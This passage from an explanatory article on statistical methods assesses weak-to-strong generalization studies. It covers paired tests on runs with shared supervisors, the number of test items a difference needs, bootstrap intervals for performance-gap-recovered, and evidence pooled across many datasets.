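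| Dataset | Uniform ensemble | RAVEN | Difference | t | p | 95 per cent interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 49.38 ± 3.04 | 52.79 ± 3.92 | 3.41 | 2.17 | 0.04 | 0.1 to 6.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 72.18 ± 3.29 | 73.67 ± 2.81 | 1.49 | 1.09 | 0.29 | −1.4 to 4.4 |
| FMoW | 27.54 ± 1.56 | 29.46 ± 3.07 | 1.92 | 1.76 | 0.10 | −0.4 to 4.3 |

Only the iWildCam result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would not be significant at 0.017, the threshold corrected for making three tests. Averaged over the three datasets, RAVEN leads by 2.27 points with a standard error of 0.78, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. On this first calculation, RAVEN is probably better on average across these benchmarks, but the runs are not enough to tell which ones it is better on.

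### Ten runs that share supervisors

The runs are not independent, however, because Jeon and colleagues reused supervisors to save computing. Run k of each three-model ensemble method used supervisors k, k+1 and k+2. This reuse has two opposing effects.

The helpful one is that run k of RAVEN and run k of the uniform ensemble had the same three supervisors. A good trio raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared luck. A paired test does this for each run and then tests whether the ten differences average to zero. Its advantage depends on the correlation r between the two methods' scores, because the variance of a difference is

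$$s_{\text{RAVEN}}^2+s_{\text{ensemble}}^2-2r\,s_{\text{RAVEN}}\,s_{\text{ensemble}}$$

The paper doesn't report scores for individual runs, so r is unknown. The table shows what t would be for three possible values of r. With ten independent pairs, t has to exceed 2.26 for a p-value below 0.05.

| Correlation between the methods | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.17 | 1.09 | 1.76 |
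| 0.5 | 3.03 | 1.53 | 2.28 |
| 0.8 | 4.58 | 2.38 | 2.96 |

At a correlation of 0.8, RAVEN's lead would pass on all three datasets.

Neighbouring runs repeat much of the same information because they share two of their three supervisors. Run 1 uses supervisors 1, 2 and 3, for example, and run 2 uses 2, 3 and 4. The ten runs draw on only 12 supervisors, and only four runs (1, 4, 7 and 10) share no supervisors with one another. If a run's score were the average of independent contributions from its three supervisors, neighbouring runs would have a correlation of two thirds, and runs two apart a correlation of one third. The ten runs would then carry as much information about the mean as 3.7 independent ones, and the true standard error would be about 1.8 times what the usual formula gives.

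Pairing doesn't fully solve this, because RAVEN's lead may depend on the trio, for instance when one supervisor is much better than the other two. In the worst case, the values of t in the last row would fall to about 2.5, 1.3 and 1.6, and the threshold would rise because there would be fewer independent pairs. The student's seed adds variation that runs don't share, so the t values are probably inflated by less than this.

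The direct fix is to train 30 supervisors per dataset instead of 12, so that each run has its own three. The extra 18 would take at most 18 days on one graphics card, or a little over two days on the eight-card cluster the team used for its image experiments. An easier step is to publish the score of every run, which would let readers do the paired test themselves and repeat it on the four runs that share no supervisors.

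### Three runs for the text results

Each text experiment has three runs, which use supervisors 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. Supervisor 3 is in every run, so if it is unusual, readers can't tell from the results.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the variation. With three independent runs, the true standard deviation plausibly lies between 0.5 and 6.3 times the measured one, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

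Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain RAVEN's lead on the shifted reviews. With Llama models, RAVEN scored 71.14 ± 0.11 per cent and the next-best method 69.95 ± 0.14, a lead of more than eleven standard errors if the runs are independent. On familiar reviews, RAVEN scored 70.44 ± 0.06 and the uniform ensemble 70.33 ± 0.09, a lead of 1.8 standard errors with a p-value of about 0.16. The evidence that RAVEN is better on familiar reviews is therefore much weaker.

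### How many test questions a difference needs

More runs don't help with an unrepresentative test set, because every run is scored on the same questions. For an accuracy p measured on n independent items, the standard error from the choice of items is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Two models usually answer the same questions, and then only the questions on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference. If model A alone is right on a share b of the questions and model B alone on a share c, the standard error of the difference is

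$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the earlier example, the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 questions, and the student corrects 16 of its errors and makes 6 new ones. The paired formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points for this 10-point gain, while treating the two scores as independent would give 6.7 points.

On the medical exams in the RAVEN experiments, the smaller student's ceiling was only 1.9 points above the supervisor. Jeon and colleagues don't report the number of test questions or the standard deviations for this benchmark, so the standard error can't be calculated. By the formula, the gap would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors with about 4,200 questions if the two models' errors were unrelated, or about 2,100 if exactly one of the models was right on only 20 per cent of questions. RAVEN's 0.2-point lead over the confidence loss on the same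 exams would need roughly 370,000 questions to reach that threshold if the errors were unrelated.

The paper gives the test size for one preference experiment, which used 1,000 harmlessness prompts. RAVEN's win rate was 64.04 per cent and the uniform ensemble's was 62.73 per cent. For a single run, sampling of the prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the 1.31-point difference between the methods.

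Both formulas assume independent items. The iWildCam test has about 3,000 photographs, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points, but the photographs come from only 32 cameras. If a model's correctness on photographs from the same camera had a correlation of even 0.1, the standard error for performance at new cameras would be about 2.9 points.

### What a larger mathematics test changed

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, checked a small test set against a larger one. Their method trains the strong model on answers that the weak model gives consistently across ten attempts at the same question. The trained strong model then answers the questions this filter discarded, and the team adds the model's most consistent answers to the training data. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model supervised a 67-billion-parameter one.

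The main test was MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, so one problem changes accuracy by 0.2 points. Because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 8.2 points, that changes PGR by 2.4 percentage points. The team then tested 13 versions of the student on the full test set of 5,000 problems.

| | MATH500 | 5,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 11.4 | 9.34 |
| Strong ceiling | 19.6 | 20.12 |
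| Best student after the first stage | 21.2 (PGR 119.5%) | 19.96 (PGR 98.5%) |
| Best student on MATH500 after both stages | 21.8 (PGR 126.8%) | 20.90 (PGR 107.2%) |
| Students with a PGR above 100% | 7 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that MATH500 is reliable. Its results are similar to the full set's on which students are good, but it is much less reliable for judging whether a student beat the ceiling. The best first-stage student solved eight more problems than the ceiling on MATH500 and eight fewer on the full set.

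The first-stage student's PGR fell on the full set because the student scored lower there and the ceiling scored higher. The team attributes the lower PGRs on the full set to the supervisor's lower score, but that can't explain this student's drop. Its PGR would still be 98 per cent if the supervisor had scored 11.4 per cent, as before.

Selection probably contributed too. The 126.8 per cent is the best result from 20 combinations of filter settings that the team scored on MATH500, and the top score in such a search is likely to be due partly to chance.

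### An interval for PGR

PGR is calculated from three measured accuracies, so its interval has to allow for errors in all three. If those errors are independent, the error formula for PGR gives a standard error for the first-stage student of about 34 percentage points on MATH500 and 7 on the full set. A PGR of 119.5 per cent on MATH500 is therefore compatible with a student whose true accuracy is well below the ceiling.

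When the supervisor, student and ceiling models are tested on the same questions, the sampling errors in their accuracies aren't independent. An easy sample of questions might raise the supervisor's accuracy from 60 to 62 per cent, the student's from 70 to 72 and the ceiling's from 80 to 82, which would leave PGR at 50 per cent. Calculating a confidence interval for PGR as if the three accuracies varied independently would include this shared variation as error. Treating the supervisor and ceiling accuracies as fixed would leave out real sampling error.

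A bootstrap avoids both mistakes. It imitates repetitions of the experiment by drawing new samples from the existing results:

1. Draw supervisors at random with replacement, as many as the study trained, and keep each one's students with it. For ensembles, draw whole groups that share no members. Draw among the ceiling's runs too.
2. Draw test items with replacement, as many as the test contains, and keep every model's answer to each item. If items come from the same camera, slide or reviewer, draw the whole camera, slide or reviewer.
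3. Average the accuracies of the supervisors, the students and the ceilings on this draw, and calculate one PGR from the three averages.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the PGRs is the interval.

To compare two methods, researchers should calculate both PGRs from each draw and compute an interval for the difference. The methods' separate intervals can overlap even when one method has the higher PGR in nearly every draw.

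No confidence interval makes PGR reliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is close to zero. In the extreme case from Le and colleagues, where PGR was 661.5 per cent, the gap was smaller than the variation between seeds. If that variation were normally distributed, the ceiling would fall below the supervisor in about a third of repetitions, and PGR would change sign. The raw gain of 1.72 points is estimated much more precisely, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 3.3 points for variation between seeds. A paper should therefore report the share of bootstrap draws in which the gap was zero or negative, and use the raw gain instead of PGR if that share is more than a few per cent.

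Even these figures are rough, because the standard deviations in the preference study look odd. Of the 108 printed for the helpfulness datasets, 46 are either 0.72 or 0.77, and none is higher than 0.77. Standard deviations over three seeds are very unlikely to repeat this often by chance.

### One loss function on 21 datasets

A method can clearly outperform others on one dataset without being better in general. EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, repeated the OpenAI language experiments with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The group used the original 22 datasets, with SciQ in two versions (with and without a supporting passage), and added two more, for a total of 25. It excluded three ETHICS datasets and OpenBookQA because the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them, leaving no gap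 to recover.

EleutherAI divided each dataset into four parts. The supervisor trained on gold labels in one part and then labelled two others, one for training the student and one for deciding when to stop training. EleutherAI used the gold labels in the fourth part only for the final test. It scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so these scores aren't comparable with accuracies.

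Students trained with the auxiliary confidence loss outperformed their supervisors on all 21 remaining datasets. EleutherAI then compared this loss with ordinary cross-entropy. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. A paired t-test on the size of the differences gave a one-sided p-value of 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses only their ranks, gave 0.079. EleutherAI calls this weak evidence.

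The count of wins looks more convincing, with the confidence loss ahead on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, a given method would win at least 16 only 1.3 per cent of the time. The tests give different results because the count ignores the size of each win. The confidence loss probably helps on most datasets of this kind, but the differences are too uneven to establish that it helps on average. The two versions of SciQ are nearly the same dataset, so counting them separately slightly overstates the evidence.

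This is consistent with the large gains that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported, which came from much bigger student models. EleutherAI estimates that its own pair of models falls in the range where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect.

None of the group's other changes improved results consistently. It had students relabel their own training data and retrain from scratch, twice. It tried a loss that penalises uncertainty and one that skips examples the student is already confident about. It also trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activations and used them to predict answers directly, to replace the weak labels, or to discard the most doubtful tenth of those labels. The classifiers sometimes beat the ordinary student but did badly on many datasets, so a paper covering only two or three favourable datasets could have reported a success.

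A one-sided p-value of 0.135 from a t-test on 21 datasets corresponds to an average advantage of about a quarter of its standard deviation across datasets. A study would need about 100 datasets to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size with the same test at the 0.05 level.

With only three datasets, even a perfect record is weak evidence, because a method that is no better than its rival would win all three one time in eight. RAVEN scored higher than the uniform ensemble on all seven shifted tasks that Jeon and colleagues tested: three with images, two with text classification and two with preferences. Chance alone would produce this one time in 128. That is better evidence of a general advantage than any of the single-dataset tests, although RAVEN's developers chose the tasks.
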